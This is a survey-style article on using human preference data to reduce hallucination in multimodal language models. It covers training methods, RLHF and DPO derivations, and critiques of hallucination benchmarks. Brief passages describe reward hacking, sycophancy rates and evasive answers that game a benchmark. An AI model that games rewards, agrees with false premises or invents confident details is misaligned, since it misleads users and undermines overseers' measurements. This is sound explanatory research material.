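# Using human behaviour data to align multimodal language models and reduce hallucination

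## What hallucination is and how human data enters training

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as input, as well as text, and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of an open fridge and ask what to cook. Sometimes the answer mentions food that is not in the fridge. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a statement in the answer that the image or other input does not support. Some methods for reducing hallucination train the model on human behaviour data, which are records of what people choose, correct, look at, judge to be similar or react to.

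### How the models are built and trained

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical model as three modules. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In one such model, Qwen-VL, the language model has 7.7 billion parameters, the encoder has 1.9 billion, and the connector has about 0.08 billion, less than one per cent of the total.

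Much of the early work on hallucination started from a single model, LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They joined the vision encoder of CLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with captions, to an open chat model called Vicuna. The connector was one matrix, $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the set of features that the encoder extracts from the image, and $H_v$ is the resulting set of "visual tokens". These have the same dimensions as the vectors the language model uses for words, so the model processes an image as a sequence of extra words in its input. Later versions of LLaVA replaced the matrix with a small neural network but kept the layout, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for this kind of model.

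LLaVA's training had two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to reproduce the captions of 595,000 images. Liu and colleagues held the encoder and the language model fixed at this point and let only $W$ change. Then came supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce example answers. The examples were 158,000 questions and requests about images with a model answer to each: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 pieces of reasoning. The language model now changed along with $W$, and the encoder stayed as it was. Both stages minimise the same quantity:

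$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input (image and question together), $y$ is the example answer, $N$ is its length in tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the trainable parameters. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the next token of the example, and wrong answers do not appear in the formula.

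The model can then learn from human preferences in a third stage. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most multimodal models of the time had stopped at supervised fine-tuning.

### Types of hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a man standing to the left of one parked blue car. A model can go wrong about it in at least five ways:

- **Object:** it mentions a dog.
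- **Attribute:** it calls the car red.
- **Count:** it reports two cars.
- **Position:** it puts the man on the right.
- **Action:** it has him washing the car.

Yin and colleagues use a coarser division into existence, attribute and relationship errors, and point out that the last two require an object that the model can be wrong about. Other schemes are finer, such as the one in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which has separate categories for size and state. Its medical examples are a 1 mm tumour that the model reports as 3 mm and a normal scan in which it reports acute bleeding.

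Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct the false passages in about 1,400 model answers, which gives some idea of how common each type of hallucination is. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. The answers all came from one model, Muffin, so the proportions may differ for other models. Removing only invented objects would still leave more than half of these errors. In the same work, human judges found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, the strongest model in the comparison.

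A question can also prompt a hallucination by mentioning something that isn't in the picture. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed a picture of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data said a man. Liu and colleagues had reported a similar error in their own model. When asked about a fridge that held yogurt and strawberries, it wrongly confirmed that there was strawberry yogurt.

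The extreme case is a question about an image that does not exist. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and put the questions to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage", in which the model invents the input itself, and reserve "hallucination" for an unsupported detail added to a real task. The distinction is reasonable, but in both cases the model produces fluent text whether or not visual evidence supports it.

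### Why models hallucinate

The founding papers give two explanations for hallucination. The first is that the training text often fails to match its image. The second is that models are trained by imitation, which would cause hallucination even if every training text were accurate.

Text that doesn't match its image enters training at several points. Yu and colleagues observe in *RLHF-V* that pretraining captions, which come from the web, stay noisy even after heavy filtering. They describe training models on captions that mention things absent from the image as "essentially teaching them to hallucinate". They also blame random cropping, a routine step in image training. If the crop cuts a dog out of the photograph and the caption still mentions it, the model learns to report dogs without visual evidence.

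The fine-tuning data was also flawed, because Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write LLaVA's examples without access to the images. For each photograph, it received human-written captions and a list of labelled objects with their bounding-box coordinates, and it wrote questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture. For a photograph of people packing a car in an underground garage, it wrote a paragraph that placed one person on the left, another in the middle and a third on the right. Coordinates can support such statements, but GPT-4 could only omit or invent details that neither the captions nor the boxes recorded. Sun and colleagues note that the pipeline sometimes produced text that contradicted the image and that automatic filters could not easily catch.

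*HalluciDoctor* (2023) checked the LLaVA examples and about 3,500 from a similar model, MiniGPT-4, for hallucinations. It used one program to locate objects and another to score how well a phrase fitted the image, and found several types of hallucination in both datasets. These programs also make mistakes, so the results are better evidence that hallucinations were present than of how common they were.

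Imitation can teach a model to hallucinate because whoever wrote the example answer may have had information that the model lacks. Perhaps the writer could read the lettering on a distant sign, while the encoder, working at a resolution of a few hundred pixels a side, recorded a smudge. The loss still falls only if the model produces the lettering, so the model has to guess from what is usually written on signs in such places. Over many thousands of examples, it learns to give specific and confident answers. Sun and colleagues, who credit John Schulman with the point, write that the people who label instruction data have no insight into what the model perceives, so the training teaches it to speculate. Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss. Imitation supplies good answers but never marks a bad one as bad, so the model has little from which to learn the boundary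 between them.

If mismatched text were the only cause of hallucination, clean data would cure it. Some results suggest this. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on VQAv2, a collection of visual questions with human answers, significantly reduced hallucination, and that leaving out random cropping also helped. But VQAv2 answers are only a few words long and contain very little that the model cannot see, so the improvement fits the imitation account about equally well.

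Other results are harder to explain by dirty data alone. Sun and colleagues scored LLaVA's training examples with a model of human preferences, removed 30%, 50% or 70% of them, and retrained on the rest. Scores on their hallucination benchmark hardly changed. They suspected that the problem was a lack of negative feedback, but acknowledged that the filter may have been too weak. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined what happens when a weaker model trains on a stronger model's descriptions. In its example, the stronger model mentions a mouse beside a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background. The weaker model cannot reliably perceive such things, and after training it produces false details of the same kind, such as a mirror. Its hallucination scores on AMBER, a standard benchmark, also got worse after fine-tuning.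 The imitation account predicts this result, whereas the mismatch account would predict it only if the stronger model's descriptions were full of errors.

*ReactBench* (2026) gives a broader list of causes from later research: flawed data, a language model that overpowers a weaker vision encoder, the next-token training objective, and a gradual loss of attention to the image as an answer grows longer. Yin and colleagues report an experiment on the imbalance between the modules, in which adding noise to the image pushed models toward what the language model predicted and away from what the picture contained. Human feedback bears most directly on the data and the objective. If the encoder stays fixed, feedback on answers cannot make it record a detail that it missed, but it can teach the model to leave the detail out or say that it does not know.

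### What it means to align a model with human behaviour

The phrase "human-behavior alignment data" comes from Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Synergy between Data and Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey of how data and models improve one another. They define the aim as making a model's behaviour and decision-making more consistent with those of humans, and they name two goals within it, answers that fit human preferences and fewer hallucinations. They include hallucination because, they argue, people answer from facts and background knowledge and do not fabricate. This overstates how reliable people are, but it is a reasonable description of what users want from a model.

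The definition covers aligning both outputs and decision processes. Aligning outputs means making the model's answers resemble the ones people prefer or would give themselves. Aligning decision processes means making the model reach its answers in a more human way, for instance by relying on the parts of the image that people look at, or by treating images as similar when people find them similar. A model can give the right answer through a poor process, as when it names the right animal because of the grass behind it.

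Training can also make a model match people's preferences better while it hallucinates more. Sun and colleagues observed that training on preferences tends to make answers longer, and that users may like the longer answers even though they tend to contain more hallucinations. Preference fit (how often a model's answers, or the scores a trained judge gives them, agree with what people prefer) and the rate of hallucination therefore need to be measured separately.

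Qin and colleagues discuss feedback on answers, but their definition is wide enough for six kinds of record:

- **Choices.** A person compares two answers to the same question about an image and marks the better one.
- **Corrections.** A person rewrites the false passages of an answer and leaves the rest alone.
- **Explained rankings.** A person puts several answers in order and writes down the reasons.
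- **Gaze.** A device or an interface records where people look in an image.
- **Similarity judgements.** People say which images, or which objects in them, are most alike.
- **Audience reactions.** Viewers respond to a picture or a video, for example with likes and comments, usually with no thought of training a model.

Choices, corrections and rankings of answers can all be converted into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same input with one marked as better. In a correction, the rewritten answer is marked as better than the original. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. There is a standard mathematical method for training on preference pairs. Gaze, similarity judgements and audience reactions do not by themselves show which of two answers is better, so they must be used in training in other ways.

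### From preference pairs to a training signal

Let $x$ be the input, image and question together. Let $y_w$ be the answer that a person preferred and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on nothing but the two scores:

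$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r^*(x,y_w))}{\exp(r^*(x,y_w)) + \exp(r^*(x,y_l))} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The model assumes that answers can be scored on a single scale, which is a strong assumption for long image descriptions. Yu and colleagues found that annotators often could not agree on a ranking when each answer had its own merits and errors. The Bradley–Terry model can represent such disagreement only as chance variation around a small difference in score.

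Nobody can observe $r^*$, so researchers estimate it with a reward model: a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a score. Sun and colleagues built theirs from the LLaVA design, with the output for the last token converted into a single number. If $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ its parameters, its score gap on a pair is $\Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$. Training minimises

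$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over that collection.

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the multimodal model to raise that score. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to input $x$. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the same model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The objective is

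$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the answers that the model being trained gives to inputs from the dataset. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from. Far from those, the model being trained can find answers that score highly but that people do not like, which is called reward hacking.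 It can also collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

RLHF is laborious. It needs a separate reward model, and the multimodal model has to generate fresh answers throughout training. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes both requirements. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has the form

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

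where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high rewards. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

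The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training, the reference model and the preference pairs. Its building block is the log-ratio of an answer $y$ to the input $x$:

$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

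The fraction compares how likely the answer is now with how likely it was before preference training. The log-ratio is therefore positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less so. The DPO loss rewards a gap between the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

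Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one pair, training has made the better answer about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of $+2$) and the worse answer about 0.37 times as likely (a log-ratio of $-1$). The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The implied probability that a person prefers the better answer is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, using the natural logarithm. Before training, the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

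Rafailov and colleagues show that training weights each pair by the probability the model still assigns to the wrong ordering, here $1 - 0.57 = 0.43$, so pairs that the model orders badly count for more. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this loss lowers the probability of an answer that a person has marked as worse. Its weakness is that it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ for the better answer and $-4$ for the worse one give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.55 as $+2$ and $-1$, even though in the first case the better answer has become less likely than it was before training.

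## How preference fit and hallucination are measured

A low DPO loss shows only that a model separates the better answers from the worse ones in its training pairs. Researchers score the model's responses to new images to find out whether it now hallucinates less and whether people like its answers more. They use different tests for these two outcomes, and several of the tests have flaws serious enough to rank the worse of two models higher.

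### Counting absent objects: CHAIR and Object HalBench

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR-i is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR-s is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

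Suppose a model captions two photographs. The first caption names six objects, all of them present. The second names four, including a bench that is not there. CHAIR-i is 10% because one of the ten named objects is absent, and CHAIR-s is 50% because one of the two captions names an absent object. If the second caption also mentioned an absent dog, CHAIR-i would rise to 2 in 11, or 18%, but CHAIR-s would stay at 50%.

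A program counts the hallucinated objects. It turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" onto 80 kinds of object that people have labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. Then it checks each object against those labels and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because, with either one alone, the program counted correct mentions as hallucinations. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the human captions leave out much of what is in the picture.

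Object HalBench uses the same method on longer text. Yu and colleagues ran it with eight prompts asking for a detailed description. They reported the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image (equivalent to CHAIR-s) and the share of object mentions that were wrong (equivalent to CHAIR-i).

Both tests check only whether an object exists. A caption that calls a blue car red can get a perfect score, and so can one that invents something outside the 80 kinds. GPT-4V named an absent object in 13.6% of its descriptions on Object HalBench. Yu and colleagues' human judges, who looked for every type of hallucination in a wider set of answers, put its hallucination rate at 45.9%. The two methods can also rank models differently. InstructBLIP hallucinated much less than Qwen-VL-Chat on Object HalBench (25.9% against 43.8%) but slightly more according to the human judges (63.7%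 against 61.0%).

CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models to caption the same images under two instructions. LLaVA's CHAIR-s was 32.7% for "Generate a short caption of the image" and 62.7% for "Provide a brief description of the given image". Its captions averaged 64 words under the first instruction and 91 under the second, and a longer caption has more chances to include an object that isn't in the image.

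*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests hallucination benchmarks much as psychologists test questionnaires, reports an even bigger change from rewording "Describe the image" as "Provide a description of the image". Descriptions from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score fell from 15.1% to 3.7% because it wrote less, not because it had become better at seeing.

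A CHAIR score therefore means little without the caption length. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. If a model lowers its CHAIR score by leaving objects out, its recall drops.

### Yes-or-no questions: POPE

Li and colleagues responded to these problems with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of using captions. The usual version has 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

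POPE has three variants, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any absent objects.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop.

The popular and adversarial variants exist because models tend to invent objects that are common or that often appear with objects in the image. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO. In images with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

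The main score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). It can flatter a poor model. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that says "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%$$

On the random variant, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and got an F1 of 69%, although its accuracy was only 54%.

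Some of POPE's answers are also wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs for *RePOPE*. Of the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" questions. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli, and had missed people standing in the background. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) lists similar mistakes, along with cases that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

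Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 of 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. On the random variant, the corrections nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models.

Label errors also limit how high a score can go. On the adversarial variant, a model with perfect vision would lose about 6 points to wrong labels. If it matched the ambiguous labels half the time, it would lose another 5 points and score about 89%. *SHIELD* (2025) reports adversarial accuracies of 85.3% for Qwen2-VL, 85.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 86.2% for Qwen3-VL. The score has barely changed over three generations of models, quite possibly because label errors leave almost no room for improvement.

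Another weakness is that a model's answering habits can determine its score. Yan and colleagues negated the questions, which flipped every correct answer, and retested the same models. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to only 2% of the negated questions. Across 20 model versions, the correlation between the original and negated scores was just 0.36. Part of this could be due to trouble with negation, a language problem rather than a visual one, but a test of visual perception should not depend so much on phrasing.

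Sun and colleagues say that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict its own detailed descriptions, so a model with a good POPE score may still hallucinate in the long answers that users read.

### Open questions and the dispute over GPT-4 as judge

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench alongside their training method. It has 96 questions, twelve for each of eight types, which models answer in their own words. Six types cover attributes, comparisons, counts, positions, surroundings and objects that are not in the image. The seventh requires a description of the whole image, and the eighth is a mixed group that includes reading text. Sun and colleagues chose the questions adversarially, keeping ones that made the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate.

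GPT-4 marks the answers without seeing the images. It receives the question, the model's answer, a list of objects in the image and a human-written reference answer. It scores the model's answer from 0 to 6 on how informative it is and whether it contains a hallucination. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which answers scoring 0 to 2 count as hallucinated and those scoring 3 to 6 do not.

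Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark but concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations, because the text annotations are incomplete. If an answer mentions a lamp that the annotations omit, GPT-4 cannot check whether the lamp is there. Yu and colleagues therefore kept GPT-4's scores for informativeness and had people judge the hallucinations.

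The two findings are compatible. The 94% comes from the answers of only two models, LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B. The questions were chosen because LLaVA-13B got them wrong, so a judge that flagged every LLaVA-13B answer would also have agreed with people much of the time. In a broader check with GPT-4o as judge and 20 versions of nine models, Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between MMHal-Bench scores and human evaluation. That is good enough to tell a bad model from a good one, but a weak basis for ranking two similar models.

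Results from different years are hard to compare because the judge model has changed. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 version that Sun and colleagues used. *SHIELD* uses a later version of GPT-4 instead, and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses GPT-4.1 mini.

MMHal-Bench also has only 96 questions, so a reported improvement of one or two percentage points amounts to about one or two answers. A measured rate of 17.5% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points either way.

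Researchers disagree somewhat about how to get better verdicts from a judge model. Yan and colleagues argue that such models are bad at grading on a scale, and they built a benchmark of 4,000 questions that gives the judge narrower tasks. The judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional false claims. The resulting scores correlated with human evaluation at 0.96.

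*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a conflicting result. A single overall grade from a judge model matched human labels on about 80% of answers, while two methods that checked answers claim by claim matched them on about 62% and 64%. The claim-by-claim methods caught most of the hallucinations but also flagged many sound answers. This result concerns verdicts on single answers, whereas the other concerns the average scores of whole models, which may explain some of the conflict.

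Another option is to pay people to find hallucinations. Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval from 146 samples, combining 50 Object HalBench prompts with the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. Annotators mark each hallucinated passage and label it as an error about objects, positions, numbers or something else. Of the measures described so far, this one comes closest to what a user would call a hallucination. But every new model needs a new round of annotation, and another team's annotators may be stricter or more lenient. With only 146 samples, the margin of error on GPT-4V's 45.9% hallucination rate is also about 8 points.

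### Measuring what people prefer

None of these tests was designed to measure whether people like an answer, so a model can have a low hallucination rate and still give answers that nobody wants. On MMHal-Bench, an answer that avoids the question without inventing anything should score between 3 and 6, so a model that replied "I am not sure" to all 96 questions could come close to a hallucination rate of zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend also running LLaVA-Bench.

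LLaVA-Bench covers conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a reference answer written by a text-only GPT-4. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference answer's rating, so ratings of 7.2 and 8 give a score of 90. Scores can exceed 100, and GPT-4V got 102.5 for detailed description. Researchers treat LLaVA-Bench as a measure of preference fit, although the ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people.

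Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that scores for hallucination and preference fit can each improve without the other. Adding yes-or-no questions from VQAv2 to LLaVA's fine-tuning data improved its results on two hallucination tests, raising the POPE score from 76 to 82 and the MMHal-Bench average from 1.3 to 2.0. But its score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures preference fit, fell from 81.0 to 30.4. In another experiment, ordinary RLHF raised LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4 and left MMHal-Bench at 1.8.

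Captioning models had this problem before chat models did. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that training captioning models to maximise CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, often made them hallucinate more. For one model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

WildVision collects actual votes. People put a question about an image to two anonymous models and choose the answer they like better. An Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, turns the votes into a ranking. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

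$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. WildVision also computes a win rate on a fixed set of questions, using a judge model to compare each answer with a reference model's answer. Votes and win rates both record an overall choice, so an invented detail does not lower a model's score if the voter misses it or prefers the answer anyway.

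Reward models judge answers, so they need their own tests. VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2 consist of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

VL-RewardBench includes many pairs that differ by a hallucination, Multimodal RewardBench adds areas such as knowledge and safety, and its second version also covers answers with generated or edited images. Overall accuracy on any of them therefore mixes several skills, and a reward model's rank has not reliably predicted how useful it is in training. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, although RLHF uses the scores themselves.

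### When every offered answer is wrong

Most multiple-choice tests include a correct option, so a model can do well by picking the least implausible one. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, which tests whether models can reject all the specific options. It has 22,831 questions about objects, relations and attributes, each with four specific answers and "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo drafted the questions from detailed image annotations, and human reviewers discarded 45% of the drafts.

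Tong and colleagues tested 19 open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The best, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, got 73.5% right, and Qwen2.5-VL got 72.2%. Then they removed the correct specific answers, so that "None of the above" was right every time. Qwen2.5-VL dropped to 28.9% and GLM-4.1V-Thinking to 0.06%. Several models never chose the right option, and most scored below 20%, which Tong and colleagues give as the level of chance.

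These numbers probably reflect test-taking habits as well as perception. Cambrian scored highest of the models on the altered questions, with 60.7%, and lowest on the normal ones, with 55.6%. A general tendency to pick "None of the above" would explain both results. In a second stress test, Tong and colleagues replaced every image with random noise, and Qwen2.5-VL chose "None of the above" 90.5% of the time. The model can therefore use that option, but it mostly fails to when the picture makes a wrong answer look plausible.

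Larger models also rarely decline to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they should. Under a standard instruction, GPT-5 abstained 3.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 0.5% of the time. A much stronger instruction to abstain raised these rates to 23.0% and 21.6%. Because the prompt has such a large effect, two papers that use different prompts could report very different abstention rates for the same model.

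### Hallucination rates in 2026

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026) has the widest recent comparison. Its benchmark, UniHall, contains 2,170 questions on image content, instruction following and factual knowledge. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for some of the models. "Image content" covers the existence, attributes and relations of objects. "Failure to refuse" means answering when the model should have declined, and "sycophancy" means going along with something false in the prompt.

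| Model | All questions | Image content | Failure to refuse | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 21.7 | 68.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 22.5 | 85.5 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 27.3 | 86.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 25.9 | 98.0 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 47.3 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 51.5 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the paper reports an accuracy of 70.2% and a hallucination rate of 29.8%. These add up to 100%, so in effect every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, including a wrong answer to a question about world knowledge. The test also penalises long answers, which partly explains why Gemini does worse than GPT. The questions are hard, so GPT-5's rate of about a quarter does not show how often it makes things up in ordinary conversations.

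An overall rate can also hide a large change in one of its components. Between the pretrained version of InternVL3.5-14B and the version after reinforcement learning, the overall rate rose from 40.8% to 41.4%, while sycophancy rose from 24.5% to 39.0%.

Rates on MMHal-Bench are lower. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) reports 17.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. In 2023, Yu and colleagues' human judges found hallucinations in 31.3% of GPT-4V's answers and 52.1% of LLaVA 1.5's on the same questions. The judges differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but small open models have clearly improved a lot on this test. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate is 17.5% on MMHal-Bench but 32.7% on UniHall, so a rate means little unless the test is named.

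Questions about several images at once are harder. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 63.1%.

It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* suggests that stronger reasoning can make a model's answers less grounded in the image, citing GPT-5.2's higher rate than GPT-5's, but those models differ in many ways. In the same paper's tests of MiMo-VL-7B, turning reasoning on lowered the rate slightly, from 37.5% to 37.0% in one version and from 39.6% to 36.2% in another. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has similar evidence from HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions written by experts. In four comparisons, the setting or version with more reasoning scored 3.6 to 7.3 points higher.

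A model may answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six popular visual benchmarks with the images removed, and on average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from that benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, without seeing any X-rays. These benchmarks measure accuracy rather than hallucination, but a hallucination test with predictable questions could have the same weakness. One way to check is to rerun the test without the images and see how far the score falls.

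## Choosing the better of two answers

The simplest human behaviour to record is a choice between two answers to the same question about an image. In 2023, Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such choices and used them to train LLaVA-RLHF, the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. After training, the model's answers scored much higher on how well they matched human preferences, but it is doubtful whether fewer of them contained hallucinations.

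### Collecting the choices

Sun and colleagues set aside 60,000 of LLaVA's 158,000 fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned a model on the other 98,000 and on 122,000 examples from datasets that people had annotated: yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and captions from Flickr30k. They called the model LLaVA-SFT+ and made versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

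The researchers took 10,000 of the conversations they had set aside and had the model answer the last question in each again, with enough randomness that repeated attempts differed. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and first judged which answer had fewer hallucinations. They judged which was more helpful or less incorrect only if the answers tied. This order was meant to rank an honest but dull answer above a helpful one with an invented detail.

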